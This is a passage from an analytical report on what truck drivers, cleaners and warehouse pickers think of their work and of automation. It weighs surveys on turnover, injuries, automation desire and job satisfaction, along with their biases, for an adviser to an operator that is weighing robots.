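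Part of the gap exists because the better jobs attract experienced drivers who would quit less often anywhere. One study in the National Academies review comes closer to isolating the effect of working conditions. It found that drivers assigned to a single customer for a long period quit less often than drivers sent to whatever load came up, even when pay was the same. Other studies link turnover to ineffective supervisors and to earnings that vary from week to week, but these associations do not establish why drivers left.

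The turnover figures come from trade associations' surveys of their own members, and the sample of truckload carriers may not be representative. But the gap between sectors is too large and persistent for sampling problems to explain all of it. Wolfe puts current turnover at 44.2 percent in for-hire trucking and 17.1 percent in private fleets. The for-hire figure covers more than large truckload carriers, so it doesn't show that turnover at those carriers has halved.

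Quitting also depends on what other work is available. Turnover at large truckload carriers fell to 39 percent in 2009 and 2010, when blue-collar openings were scarce, and rose to 106 percent after the recession. The job is unlikely to have changed enough in pleasantness to explain that swing.

### Cleaners

*Crafting a Job* (2001), by the organizational psychologists Amy Wrzesniewski and Jane Dutton, is the best-known research on how cleaners see their work, but it draws on interviews with only 28 hospital cleaners, who all had the same official duties. Some disliked cleaning and thought it took little skill. They did what the job required and had little to do with anyone else. Others enjoyed cleaning and considered it skilled. They talked to patients and visitors, timed their work to suit the rest of the ward, and saw themselves as helping patients recover.

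Wrzesniewski and Dutton call it "job crafting" when workers change their tasks, their relationships at work or how they think about the job. The contented cleaners had changed all three. Because they had taken on extra tasks, their job was to some extent different from the other group's. An expert who judged the work from the official job description would be judging a job that the contented cleaners no longer did.

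With only 28 people, the interviews cannot show how common either group is. They also don't show whether enjoying the job led these cleaners to expand it or expanding it led them to enjoy it. Hospital cleaners can connect a clean floor with someone's recovery unusually easily, while a cleaner who works at night in an empty office has no patients to talk to. Cleaners' answers about purpose in the European survey varied widely, as one would expect if both attitudes were common, but other differences between cleaners could also explain this.

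How other people treated workers also mattered. In the hospital interviews, cleaners described doctors who acted as if the cleaners weren't there, and patients who thanked them. A hospital could address the doctors' behavior at almost no cost and without changing the cleaning work.

Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner wrote about respect in *"How Can You Do It?"* (1999), a theoretical paper on dirty work, the sociologists' term for jobs that other people consider physically, socially or morally tainted. They argued from earlier field studies that people in such jobs often do not think badly of themselves, because groups of workers develop shared ways of seeing the job.

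Workers in stigmatized jobs can come to see their work more positively in several ways. Reframing gives the stigmatized part of the job a positive meaning, as when a cleaner thinks of scrubbing toilets as preventing infection. Recalibrating changes how much each part counts, so a few minutes comforting a patient can outweigh hours of mopping. Refocusing shifts attention to something without stigma, such as finishing early enough to pick up their children from school. Workers may also discount the opinions of people who look down on them.

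A cleaner who likes the job because it finishes early would lose little if a machine scrubbed the floors and the hours stayed the same, but one who takes pride in preventing infection might lose what made the job worth doing. The adviser should not assume that this pride is only a way of coping, since cleaning a hospital does help prevent infection.

Ashforth and Kreiner did not survey workers, and the field studies they used may have missed people who felt ashamed of their work and left. Neither their paper nor the hospital study measured how much pay, hours and injuries matter to cleaners compared with the tasks themselves. The evidence shows that people with the same official cleaning job can see it in opposite ways, but not what most cleaners would like to change.

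### Warehouse workers

Researchers have collected far more data on warehouse workers, much of it about Amazon, which employs an estimated 29 percent of those in the United States. *Pain Points* (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023) surveyed 1,484 of Amazon's frontline warehouse staff at 451 facilities. Forty-one percent reported having been injured on the job at Amazon, and 52 percent felt burned out. Sixty-nine percent had taken unpaid time off in the past month because of pain or exhaustion from the job.

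The researchers, at the University of Illinois Chicago, had no list of employees to sample from, so they advertised on Facebook to people who listed Amazon as their employer or were likely to live near its warehouses. They offered respondents a chance to win a $175 gift card. To catch impostors, they asked for the code of the respondent's warehouse and included a fake code in the question. They weighted the answers to match the gender, race and ethnicity of Amazon's workforce.

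People with a grievance may still have been more likely to click on the advertisement or finish a 98-question survey. About a third of the frontline workers who started it stopped before the midpoint. The sample may also include too many long-serving employees, since 70 percent had worked there for more than a year and Amazon's warehouse turnover is unusually high. That would raise the overall injury figure, because 53 percent of employees who had worked there for more than five years reported an injury, compared with 31 percent of those who had worked there for less than six months.

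However, 64 percent of the respondents agreed that workers' safety is a high priority at Amazon, and 75 percent felt free to report safety problems. A quarter said the job had been good for their physical health, perhaps because it keeps them moving, while 40 percent said it had been bad.

Amazon itself reported a much lower rate of 6.7 injuries per 100 workers for 2022. This is an annual rate, so the closest comparison is with survey respondents who had worked there for a year or less, about 32 percent of whom reported an injury. Official records leave out many minor injuries, while survey respondents decided for themselves what counted as an injury. Among the injured, 27 percent described their latest injury as a bruise and 20 percent as a cut, though some chose more than one type.

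Gutelius and Pinto doubt that definitions explain most of the gap and suspect underreporting. About a third of injured workers had not reported their injury. Of these, 53 percent said the injury wasn't serious, but 25 percent feared negative consequences. The true rate of injuries that should be recorded probably lies between the two figures. Even the official rate for warehousing as a whole, 5.5 per 100 workers, is about twice the average for all industries.

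The figure for unpaid time off also needs careful interpretation, because the question included voluntary time off, unpaid leave that Amazon offers when it has more staff than it needs. A tired worker who accepts an offer to go home early counts the same as one who is in too much pain to come in. Still, 34 percent had taken unpaid time off for pain or exhaustion three or more times in a month, which is hard to explain as occasionally accepting an offer to leave early.

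Many complaints concerned pace. Forty-five percent said it was hard to keep up, and 44 percent said they could not take breaks when they needed to. Amazon enforces the pace with technology that records how quickly people scan items and how long they go without scanning any. Seventy-seven percent said the technology can detect, always or most of the time, whether they are actively working. In a representative survey of hourly warehouse workers at all employers, the figure was 47 percent. Such close monitoring therefore seems to be partly Amazon's choice rather than a necessity for warehouses.

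Forty-five percent of workers thought Amazon used the monitoring mainly to control or discipline them, while 36 percent thought it was mainly to help them develop their skills. An outsider who described the scanners only as surveillance would leave out the second group's view.

*Handling Hardship* (Gutelius and Pinto, 2024) reports that 65 percent of the same workers said they earned more than in their previous job, and most made between $16 and $20 an hour. Even so, 53 percent had experienced some form of food insecurity in the past three months, such as eating less than they thought they should, and 48 percent had experienced housing insecurity, usually worry about the rent or mortgage. Only 13 percent had ever received a promotion.

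Many of these workers find Amazon better than their last job, though it still doesn't pay enough to live on. An expert who notices that they miss meals may not make the same comparison. Food preparation was the most common previous occupation among those the survey listed. Its median wage in 2023 was $15.50 an hour, compared with $19.26 in the broad group that includes most warehouse jobs. Pickers who lost their jobs to robots and went back to kitchens would probably be poorer, even if picking had hurt their knees.

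Gutelius and Pinto list health, monitoring, fairness, workers' say in decisions and economic security among the topics of their questionnaire, but not enjoyment of the work itself. In the general evidence on satisfaction, Gallup's figures for American warehousing were poor on several measures, and storage laborers in Estonia were among the least satisfied workers. Neither source shows whether people dislike moving goods or the conditions in which they do it.

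### Which complaints would remain under better conditions?

The Amazon survey does allow a rough estimate for pace. Gutelius and Pinto compared workers according to how often they felt pressure to work faster:

| Reported by worker | Never feel pressure | Rarely | Sometimes | Always or most of the time | All workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury at Amazon | 26% | 28% | 38% | 53% | 41% |
| Moderate or severe leg, knee or foot pain | 22% | 36% | 43% | 66% | 49% |
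| Burnout | 15% | 23% | 45% | 78% | 52% |

If pressure caused all of these differences and Amazon removed it completely, the share of workers with an injury would fall from 41 to 26 percent, and the share with burnout from 52 to 15 percent. Most of the burnout would disappear, but more than 60 percent of the injured workers would still have been injured. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because workers who never feel pressure may have lighter duties, and workers who are already hurt may find the normal pace harder.

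So burnout seems to come mainly from working conditions, while injury and pain seem to come largely from the tasks themselves, which keep workers on their feet for hours, lifting, twisting and bending. Better equipment or more frequent rotation between tasks might reduce injury and pain further, but at some point the operator would be redesigning the job.

Robots do not necessarily solve this problem if people still work alongside them. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, whose research Gutelius and Pinto discuss, found higher injury rates in Amazon facilities with more robotics, although traumatic injuries were less common there. They attributed a rise in sprains and strains at busy times to faster, less varied work. An operator who automated the walking and left people to do the lifting could make the remaining job worse.

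Reasons for quitting are harder to sort. Of 307 workers who had quit Amazon, 18 percent gave workload or pace as their main reason and 12 percent gave injury or ill health from the job. The other 70 percent had other main reasons, which could be anything from boredom to a move to another city.

Truckers complain mostly about their working conditions. All of their top five concerns in 2025 could in principle change while people kept driving trucks, though better parking depends partly on governments, and fixing problems with brokers and delays depends partly on other companies. The same is true of their leading reasons for seeking a new job in 2026. Time at home is a partial exception, because long-distance driving has to take people away from home for some of the week. But less-than-truckload carriers and private fleets show that time at home can be more predictable.

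These counts exaggerate how content workers are with their tasks. Carriers and recruiters ask about things that carriers can change, and people who can't bear driving may have quit before anyone surveys them. Dislike of the tasks shows up more clearly when researchers ask cleaners to describe their work in their own words, or ask pickers where they feel pain. The evidence therefore supports the claim that most recorded complaints are about conditions, but it doesn't support a specific percentage.

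Employers won't necessarily improve the conditions, either. The National Academies explain that truckload carriers compete mainly on price. A carrier could raise pay or send drivers home more often, but either may cost more than it saves in recruitment and training. This is partly why turnover has stayed high for more than 25 years. The warehouse operator may face a similar choice. If the operator can afford a slower pace, the adviser should compare the robots with picking at that pace. If the operator has ruled it out, the adviser should ask the pickers about the robots and the job as it is now, since those are their real alternatives.

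## Which work people want machines to take over

*Automation desire* is how much a worker wants a machine to take over a given task. A picker may want a robot to take over some tasks but still want to keep the job. Researchers have measured automation desire mostly among people who work at computers, and they know much less about which tasks drivers, cleaners and pickers would hand over to machines.

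### How researchers measure automation desire

The largest source is WORKBank, a database that Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University describe in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Between January and May 2025, they gathered ratings from 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations. The ratings cover 844 tasks from a US Department of Labor database of what people in each occupation do.

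Participants first talked about their work in a short spoken interview. They then saw tasks from their own occupation and skipped any they had never done. For each remaining task, they were asked to suppose an AI could do it completely and answer, "how worried would you be that your job will be replaced?" They were also asked, "Without thinking about salary, how much do you enjoy doing this task?"

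They rated their automation desire only after that. The researchers asked, "If an AI system can do this task for you completely ..." The possible answers were 1 (not at all), 2 (slightly), 3 (moderately), 4 (a lot) and 5 (entirely).

The earlier questions made people think about the drawbacks before they answered. But the scale has no negative values, so someone who strongly opposes handing over a task has to give the same answer as someone who merely sees no need for help with it.

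For 46.1 percent of the tasks, the average rating was above 3, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude to automation. Only about 7 percent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6 percent averaged 2 or less.

People who rated a task 3 or higher could choose several reasons for automating it. In 69 percent of these answers, they said automation would free their time for higher-value work. In 47 percent they called the task repetitive or tedious, and in 26 percent they called it stressful.

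Tax preparers gave the highest possible rating, 5, to having AI schedule appointments with clients. Payroll clerks gave 4.6 to having it correct past errors in people's pay. Ticket agents gave only 1.5 to having it trace lost baggage, a task many outsiders would probably have guessed they would be glad to hand over. Logistics analysts wanted AI to analyze logistics operations (4.33) but not to contact vendors about available materials (1.5).

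The exact order of the tasks is unreliable because they averaged at most about eight ratings each. People who rated the same task also disagreed a lot. After Shao and colleagues controlled for participants' demographics and attitudes to AI, differences between tasks explained only 5 percent of the remaining variation in how much people wanted tasks automated.

That share rises to about 40 percent in a subset of 238 tasks, but a higher figure was almost inevitable because the researchers chose tasks on which raters agreed and whose average ratings were far from the overall mean. An adviser can still infer little from a task's average rating about what a particular worker wants.

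People earning less than $30,000 a year wanted automation less than people in every higher income band, other things being equal, though some of these differences could be due to chance. Perhaps they had more reason to fear the consequences of automation. If low-paid workers in physical jobs feel the same way, the averages in WORKBank would overstate how much of their work pickers want automated.

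### Combining desire with capability

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts how completely current AI systems could do each task. Crossing the experts' ratings with the workers' gives four zones:

| | AI could do the task in early 2025 | AI could not yet do it well |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want it automated | "Green light": 43% of tasks | "R&D opportunity": 13% |
| Workers do not want it automated | "Red light": 32% | "Low priority": 13% |

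The cutoff for desire seems slightly lower for the zones than for the headline figure, since 56 percent of the tasks fall in the top row and the headline figure is 46.1 percent.

The capability ratings are out of date because AI systems have improved greatly since early 2025. Many tasks in the right-hand column probably now belong in the left. If every task in that column moved, 56 percent of the tasks would have a green light and 44 percent a red light. Progress in AI therefore lets employers automate more of the tasks that workers would gladly hand over, but also more tasks against workers' wishes.

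Workers' desire for automation may also have changed since the interviews, in which 28 percent of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI at work. Of those, 45 percent doubted that AI was accurate, capable or reliable, and 23 percent feared losing their jobs. Better systems should ease the doubts about AI's performance but could increase the fear of job loss.

Developers don't seem to have followed workers' wishes. Shao and colleagues matched companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products might serve. Forty-one percent of the matches were in the two zones where workers did not want automation. Those zones contain 44 percent of the tasks, so the share of matches was about what one would expect if workers' wishes had made no difference.

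### Creative tasks and pointless ones

For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American workers about 171 tasks. They counted a task as exposed to AI if it scored in the top quarter of an index based on patents. Workers associated the exposed tasks more strongly with creativity, happiness and autonomy, and the less exposed tasks with emotional awareness, meeting people in person and building relationships. These findings give reason to doubt that automation will take over the dull work first, as its defenders often say.

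So AI may reach some of the most enjoyable parts of office work early. But a task counts as exposed if AI could do it or substantially speed it up, and a designer who works faster with AI may enjoy designing just as much. Patents are also a better guide to what inventors are working on than to what employers have bought. Ranjit and colleagues extended their results to 10,131 tasks by having language models simulate workers' ratings, but people rated only the original 171.

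In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) studied what workers would like to delegate. They appear to have used the same survey, since the numbers of workers and tasks match and two researchers worked on both papers, so the second paper does not independently confirm the first.

Ghia and colleagues adapted Graeber's theory of pointless jobs to individual tasks. Workers rated how much they agreed with five statements, including that the task feels pointless, that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it, and that they do it only to satisfy bureaucracy or keep up appearances. The researchers combined the ratings into one score and compared it with answers to WORKBank's question about desire for automation.

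People's desire to have a task automated rose by 0.39 points on the five-point scale for each standard deviation increase in how pointless they found it. The relationship is clear but not very large. The analysis held the task constant, so it in effect compared people who do the same task, and those who found it more pointless were keener to delegate it. An outsider who looks only at the task would miss this difference.

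One person can also find some tasks much more meaningful than others. A nurse in the survey found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but found recording patients' information and vital signs less meaningful. Asking the nurse only whether the job was meaningful would not have shown which part to automate.

The tasks that workers found most pointless included processing loan applications and preparing legal documents. Ghia and colleagues point out that such tasks may still serve a purpose, such as compliance or accountability. Processing a loan application presumably also matters to the applicant. If workers find a task pointless, that is a reason to offer them help with it, but not to abolish it.

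WORKBank and both 2026 papers concern tasks that people can do on a computer. Shao and colleagues defined AI agents as systems that cannot act physically, and used a language model to remove occupations that do not mainly involve computers. This excluded driving, mopping and lifting, as well as any paperwork that drivers do between trips.

The method would still work in a warehouse, where the operator could ask pickers about walking to the shelves, reaching, lifting and scanning as separate tasks. Shao and colleagues' results suggest that pickers would disagree with one another and that an average for "picking" would hide much of what they want.

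### What people in physical jobs expect from automation

*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that comes closer to the work that pickers do. In January 2024 the polling company Ipsos surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, over half of them in the United States. Amazon, which has an interest in how workers see automation, sponsored the survey, but the researchers say they designed it and conducted the research independently.

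Workers said whether they expected automation and new technology to be good or bad for five aspects of their own work. These expectations differ from wanting automation, because a person can expect a robot to make work safer and still not want it. The table gives the percentage of workers who expected a good effect minus the percentage who expected a bad one. "Physical" jobs are those in operations, production and warehousing. The table covers only workers who spend most or all of their working time on routine tasks.

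| Type of routine job | Safety and comfort | Pay | Autonomy | Career growth | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, little problem-solving | +32 | −7 | +7 | +17 | −6 |
| Office, little problem-solving | +30 | −6 | +11 | +28 | −5 |
| Physical, much problem-solving | +33 | +27 | +25 | +33 | +22 |
| Office, much problem-solving | +43 | +25 | +33 | +45 | +25 |

Most pickers probably belong in the first row. On balance, people in that row expected automation to make them safer and more comfortable, but slightly worse paid and less secure in their jobs. Office workers with similar routines expected much the same, so whether the work is physical seems to matter little.

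Problem-solving matters more. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that people who have problems to solve, unlike those with only routine work, can imagine using the time a machine saves them. The difference between the two groups shrinks considerably when the researchers account for job satisfaction, feeling valued and similar factors, so it may partly reflect that people who solve problems have better jobs in general.

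Satisfied workers expected more good from automation than dissatisfied workers did, so the pickers' favorable ratings of their jobs are not evidence that they would oppose robots. Some people may be optimistic about both their jobs and automation.

In the United States, workers with less education were more optimistic about how automation would affect their job security. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that ignorance explains this, though an expert might think so. They note that workers who used more advanced technology were also more optimistic, and that the team's visits to factories suggested replacing workers is hard. However, a survey of workers leaves out people who lost their jobs to a machine and have not found another.

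Optimism also depended on how concrete the question was. Among participants who saw a picture of a humanoid robot called Phoenix, 58 percent agreed that it would displace jobs and 16 percent disagreed. Armstrong and colleagues think a picture of a particular robot may remind people of public warnings about automation. People may also find it easier to imagine losing a job to a robot than to "new technology."

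### An experiment with a bonus and a say

The MIT survey included an experiment on what might improve workers' attitudes. Participants imagined their employer was about to introduce a technology to help them do their core work faster and more reliably. They all read the same four comments from fictional colleagues. One colleague feared job cuts, one hoped the company would grow, and one doubted that management understood the work. The fourth would support the technology if it automated only the 20 percent of the job they hated.

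The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. In the first, the employer had already made a plan for introducing Alpha. In the second, the employer asked for workers' feedback and promised to use it in the plan. In the third, workers who used Alpha to become more efficient could earn a higher bonus. Everyone then rated how Alpha would affect their job.

The average in the first group was about 3.20 on a five-point scale. The bonus raised it by 0.05 points, a statistically significant improvement. A say in how the employer used Alpha lowered it by 0.03 points, which could be due to chance.

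An improvement of 0.05 points is tiny, and the survey could detect it only because nearly 6,000 people took part in each comparison. But the experiment is weak evidence that giving workers a say makes no difference, because participants read a single promise from an imaginary employer, and many may have doubted that anyone would act on their feedback. Armstrong and colleagues make a similar point and add that workers who feel valued by their real employers are more positive about automation.

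The bonus might have a different effect in a warehouse. Because it depends on each person's efficiency, it could add to the pressure that Amazon workers associate with burnout. A picker who welcomes the money in a survey might regret the pace a year later.

### The work that remains

Robots may change the work of people who keep their jobs. In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023) combined surveys of workers in 14 industries across 20 European countries, from 2010, 2015 and 2021, with the number of robots per 10,000 workers in each industry. They used a statistical method intended to separate the effect of robots from other changes in the same industries.

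Doubling the number of robots per worker reduced the meaningfulness that workers reported by 0.9 percent and their autonomy by 1 percent. These effects are small, but robot numbers have much more than doubled. *Robots make your work less meaningful*, the researchers' Brookings summary for a general audience, reports that the average growth between 2005 and 2020 reduced meaningfulness by 3.4 percent and autonomy by 4 percent for the average worker. The meaningfulness measure has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so meaningfulness fell by roughly a sixth of a standard deviation.

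People lost a similar amount of meaningfulness whatever their tasks or skill level. Only people with repetitive tasks lost autonomy, while those who worked with computers, and so may have controlled the robots, lost none. Pickers who end up feeding a robot would probably be among those who lose autonomy.

Nikolova and colleagues studied industrial robots, which mostly handle and move objects in places such as car factories. They excluded service robots, which usually include cleaning machines and many of the vehicles that carry goods around warehouses. Their figures are therefore a warning about what could happen to pickers rather than a forecast.

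They also describe a case study by Barrett and colleagues of a hospital pharmacy that installed a robot to dispense drugs. The pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients, so their work became more interesting. The pharmacy assistants, who had fetched the medicines much as pickers fetch goods, now only loaded the robot, which determined where everything went. They felt less competent and less autonomous.

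The technicians gained status because the robot often broke down and only they had permission to repair it. Some assistants also knew how to repair it, so the hospital could have given them some of the more interesting work without changing the robot. The warehouse operator will face the same choice if the robots jam and the pickers know why.

### How far automation has reached the three trades

Driverless trucks are on American roads, but in very small numbers. In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Paxton (2026) reports that the developer Aurora had driven 440,000 miles with its autonomous vehicles by June 2026. Four or five long-distance drivers would cover that distance in a year if each drove about 100,000 miles. The carrier Hirschbach Motor Lines has agreed to buy 500 vehicles equipped with Aurora's system.

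Aurora launched its second-generation trucks in July, and the manufacturer Roush aimed to be building 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Even if each truck did the work of three drivers, a year's production at that rate would replace only about one in 700 of America's 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers.

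Aurora's competitor Kodiak has run trucks with nobody at the wheel on private roads in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region, as a photograph in Knutsson's *Truckers may soon share highways with 100 driverless rigs* (2026) shows. In September, Kodiak still expected by the end of the year to begin driverless long-haul service, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

Both companies are automating long highway runs. Drivers complain more about other parts of the job, such as unpaid waits at docks, poor parking and nights away from home. Driverless trucks could leave people with local routes that get them home every evening, but could also leave them with the unpaid waits at docks.

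In *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, Popa (2026) reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to repeal California's rules on autonomous trucks days before Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test them. The lawsuit is good evidence of what the union's leaders want, but it does not show what most drivers would think of a system that drove the dull stretches while they stayed in the cab.

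The industry surveys provide only weak evidence. Automation was not among drivers' top five concerns in 2025, perhaps because so few of them had encountered a driverless truck. The near-even split over technology in Bulk Transporter's survey may reflect views on electronic logs more than on automated driving, since the question covered technology in general.

Robots already work alongside people in warehouses, including many Amazon facilities, so many pickers would be judging machines they have used. The MIT survey is the nearest evidence of warehouse workers' attitudes, but it groups these workers with factory and operations staff and dates from January 2024.

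The evidence on cleaning is weaker still. Nikolova and colleagues described service robot adoption as in its infancy during the period they studied, which ended in 2021, so their findings are too old to describe cleaning today. None of these surveys separately reports which tasks cleaners would hand over to machines. An adviser should not rely on office workers' answers instead, because a cleaner who would happily give up scrubbing floors may want to keep cleaning the rooms where patients talk to them.

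### Wanting help with a task and agreeing to lose the job

Suppose a picker would most like to keep her job and have a robot do the lifting. Her second choice is to keep the job as it is, and her last is to lose it. If asked how much of the lifting she wants a robot to do, she can truthfully answer "all of it," because the question compares only her first two choices. If the operator then replaces her with a robot, she gets the outcome she wanted least. The operator may be free to replace her, but the adviser should not report that she asked to be replaced.

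The automation desire question encourages this mistake because it describes a machine doing a task "for you," which suggests that you will still be there to benefit. Participants' most common reason for wanting automation was to free time for higher-value work, which they could not do if they lost their jobs. When participants described how they imagined using AI, only 16.5 percent mentioned having it do any part of their work entirely by itself.

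The earlier question about job loss does not solve the problem. Shao and colleagues asked people how worried they would be, but did not tell them to assume that the job would disappear or specify what would happen to their pay, so two people who gave the same rating may have imagined quite different futures.

The operator cannot add up the answers for separate tasks either. Asked about each task separately, a picker might want a robot to do the walking, the lifting and the scanning, each time imagining more time for the rest of the job. If robots do all three, little of the job may be left.

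Low ratings can be equally misleading. In WORKBank, people wanted automation less for tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and less when they feared for their jobs (−0.22). A picker who answers "not at all" may love picking, or may dislike it but need the wages. So neither a high nor a low rating would show whether the experts are right that picking is drudgery.

To find out whether pickers would accept losing their jobs, the operator has to ask that question directly and state the terms, including any severance pay, retraining or other jobs on offer. A picker might gladly leave with a year's pay but refuse to leave with two weeks' pay, while feeling the same about the work itself.

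## How reliable workers' reports about their jobs are

Even if the operator asks the pickers the right question, their ratings may be inaccurate because of random error or bias. Random error raises some ratings and lowers others. For example, a picker might give a lower rating after an unusually bad shift. Bias pushes ratings mostly in one direction, so averaging more of them doesn't remove it.

### Wording and audience

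Small changes in a question can greatly change the answers. The British Household Panel Survey, which followed the same households from year to year, had people rate their job satisfaction from 1 to 7. In 1991, the card showing the scale had labels for only 1, 4 and 7. From 1992, every number had a label, such as "mostly satisfied" for 6.

Conti and Pudney (2008), in *If you're happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, compared answers before and after the labels changed. Among women who answered 4 or higher in both 1991 and 1992, the share choosing 7 fell from 42 to 29 percent, while the share choosing 6 rose from 30 to 49 percent. Answers barely changed between 1992 and 1993, when the labels stayed the same, so the new labels almost certainly caused the shift.

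These women's average rating was about 6.0 in both years. An adviser that tracked the average would have detected no change, while one that tracked the share of "completely satisfied" workers would have reported a sharp fall. Satisfaction figures are also hard to compare across surveys with different scales. Corrado and Joxhe, in *The Effect of Survey Design on Extreme Response Style*, found that people choose extreme answers more often on an 11-point scale than on a 7-point one.

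People also adjust their answers to whoever is listening. From 1996 the British survey measured job satisfaction both in an interview and on a private form, and people tended to report more satisfaction in the interview. Their answers were even more positive when their children were in the room, and less positive when their partner was. Conti and Pudney speculate that people hide their contentment from a partner to keep a strong bargaining position.

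The audience for workers' answers can affect researchers' conclusions as well as the averages. Researchers had often found that women's job satisfaction depended little on their pay and hours, but Conti and Pudney found strong evidence on the private forms that it depended on both. The randomized experiments in *Survey Design and the Determinants of Subjective Wellbeing* (2015) confirm that question design and interview type influence people's answers.

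Pickers have stronger reasons to adjust their answers, because the operator can act on what they say. Those who fear for their jobs may praise the work, and those who hope for a raise or a slower pace may exaggerate their complaints. An outside organization could collect the answers anonymously, which should reduce the fear of punishment. Anonymity would not remove the incentive to exaggerate, since the pickers would still know what the survey was for.

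### Comparisons and expectations

Kaiser and Oswald (2022) note in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* that some researchers think satisfaction ratings mainly reflect how people compare their situation with other people's and with their own past. Suppose two pickers work the same shift for the same pay. One, who used to earn less in a kitchen, rates the job 8, while the other, who used to earn more on a loading dock, rates it 5.

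Both pickers may be accurately reporting how satisfied they are. Their answers mislead only if the adviser treats them as measurements of the job itself. Most of the Amazon workers who answered Gutelius and Pinto's survey earned more than in their previous job, and the comparison may have made many of them more satisfied than the job's conditions alone would have.

Lowered expectations are harder to detect. A picker might rate her job 4 in her first month and 7 in her third year, although the job is the same. She may have come to enjoy it, or she may dislike the lifting as much as ever but now use 7 to mean "as good as I can expect." Only the second case is a measurement error, though the first may still raise a moral question about preferences people form when they have few options.

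The operator could tell the cases apart by having all the pickers rate the same written description of an imaginary job. If long-serving pickers rate it higher than recruits do, they are probably using the numbers more generously. Questions with less room for interpretation also help, such as how many nights back pain kept the picker awake last week.

### The people who have left

Surveys of current staff leave out everyone who disliked the job enough to quit. Suppose a warehouse hires 100 pickers. Half of them rate the job 3 out of 10 and half rate it 8, so the average is 5.5. Over the next year, 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second leave. That leaves 10 pickers who rate the job 3 and 40 who rate it 8:

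(10 × 3 + 40 × 8) / 50 = 7.0

The average has risen by 1.5 points, though no picker changed their rating. Someone who saw only the two averages might conclude that the job had improved or that people had grown to like it. Following the same pickers over time would reveal the mistake.

Turnover causes this bias only when dissatisfied workers are more likely to leave. If half of each group had left, the average would still be 5.5. The bias could be large in long-distance trucking, where turnover is very high.

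The relevant average depends on the operator's plan. If robots would replace the current pickers, the operator needs the 7.0, because it describes the people who would lose their jobs. If the operator would keep the current pickers and use robots instead of hiring new ones, the 5.5 is a better guide to how those recruits would have felt about the job. To get that second average, the operator would have to survey recruits soon after they start or track down people who have left.

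### Mood while working

To rate a whole job, people have to sum up months of experience. Researchers can avoid this by asking people how they feel while they are working. In *Are You Happy While You Work?*, Bryson and MacKerron (2013) used a smartphone app called Mappiness, which signaled its British users at random moments. Users moved sliders to show how happy, relaxed and awake they felt, then recorded where they were, whom they were with and which of 40 activities they were doing. Because they rated their feelings first, they were less likely to report their general opinion of work instead.

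Between August 2010 and September 2011, 20,946 people with jobs gave about 1.3 million responses, or roughly 63 each. Bryson and MacKerron compared each person's mood while working with the same person's mood at other times, so differences in temperament between people could not distort the result.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people were 8.2 points less happy when they were working than when they were not. The gap was 5.4 points after the researchers accounted for what else people were doing at the time. Working ranked below waiting in line, commuting and housework, and above only being sick in bed. But people still averaged about 61 while working, compared with about 69 otherwise, so most were probably not miserable at work.

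Stress may explain much of the gap in happiness. Working lowered relaxation by 9.3 points, and when Bryson and MacKerron held relaxation constant, the happiness gap shrank to 0.8 points. A gap that small on a 100-point scale is weak support for their conclusion that work is unpleasant in itself. The calculation also doesn't prove that stress is the cause, because the happiness and relaxation sliders may partly measure the same mood.

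People's happiness at work varied a lot with where and when they worked and whether they chatted. Compared with not working, people were 6.5 points less happy when working at their workplace and 2.9 points less happy when working at home. The gap was nearly 50% larger in the early evening and at weekends. People who chatted while they worked were about as happy as when they weren't working. Many warehouse jobs involve unsocial hours and leave little time to chat, so an operator might improve pickers' moods by changing their hours or giving them more time to chat.

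The study provides little direct evidence about low-status jobs. Bryson and MacKerron did not report results by occupation, and their volunteers' median household income was about twice the national figure. Two-thirds were 35 or younger. The researchers expected work to lower happiness more in the general population, because the volunteers probably had better jobs than most people.

Their figures by income do not clearly support that expectation. The gap was about 3 points smaller for people with household incomes below £12,000 than for those in the middle income band, while the gap for people with incomes between £12,000 and £24,000 did not clearly differ from the middle band's. Bryson and MacKerron suggest that poorer people may gain more from each pound they earn, or may enjoy their leisure less, in which case the smaller gap would not mean that they enjoy work more.

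Pickers who lose their jobs will be unemployed or doing other work, so the operator isn't choosing between work and leisure. Unemployment can affect people's overall ratings of their lives differently from their momentary moods. Bryson and MacKerron cite research showing that well-being falls steeply when people become unemployed and does not recover until they leave unemployment. They also cite Knabe and colleagues, who found that unemployed people make up for feeling sadder by spending more of the day on activities they enjoy. An adviser that counted only momentary mood might therefore find little harm in replacing pickers who would be deeply dissatisfied with life afterward.

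### What workers would give up for better conditions

Workers give up nothing when they rate their jobs, so economists often look at what people will sacrifice. In theory, unpleasant jobs should pay more than pleasant ones that need the same skills, but actual wages rarely follow this pattern. *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (Mas and Pallais, 2017) reports that, in American data, people whose schedules varied from week to week earned about 8 percent less than others. Workers whom employers value highly probably get both better pay and better hours, so the gap is weak evidence that people would accept lower wages for irregular shifts.

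Mas and Pallais avoided this problem with an experiment. While recruiting staff for a national call center, they had about 7,000 applicants choose between two versions of the job. One was a nine-to-five office job on weekdays. The other had a different arrangement, such as working from home, and the researchers randomly varied the pay difference.

On average, applicants would have given up 20 percent of their pay to avoid a schedule that the employer set at short notice. Almost 40 percent would have refused such a schedule even for 25 percent more pay. They objected mainly to working evenings and weekends rather than to the unpredictability. On average, applicants would have given up 8 percent of their pay for the option of working from home, but most would have given up nothing to set their own hours.

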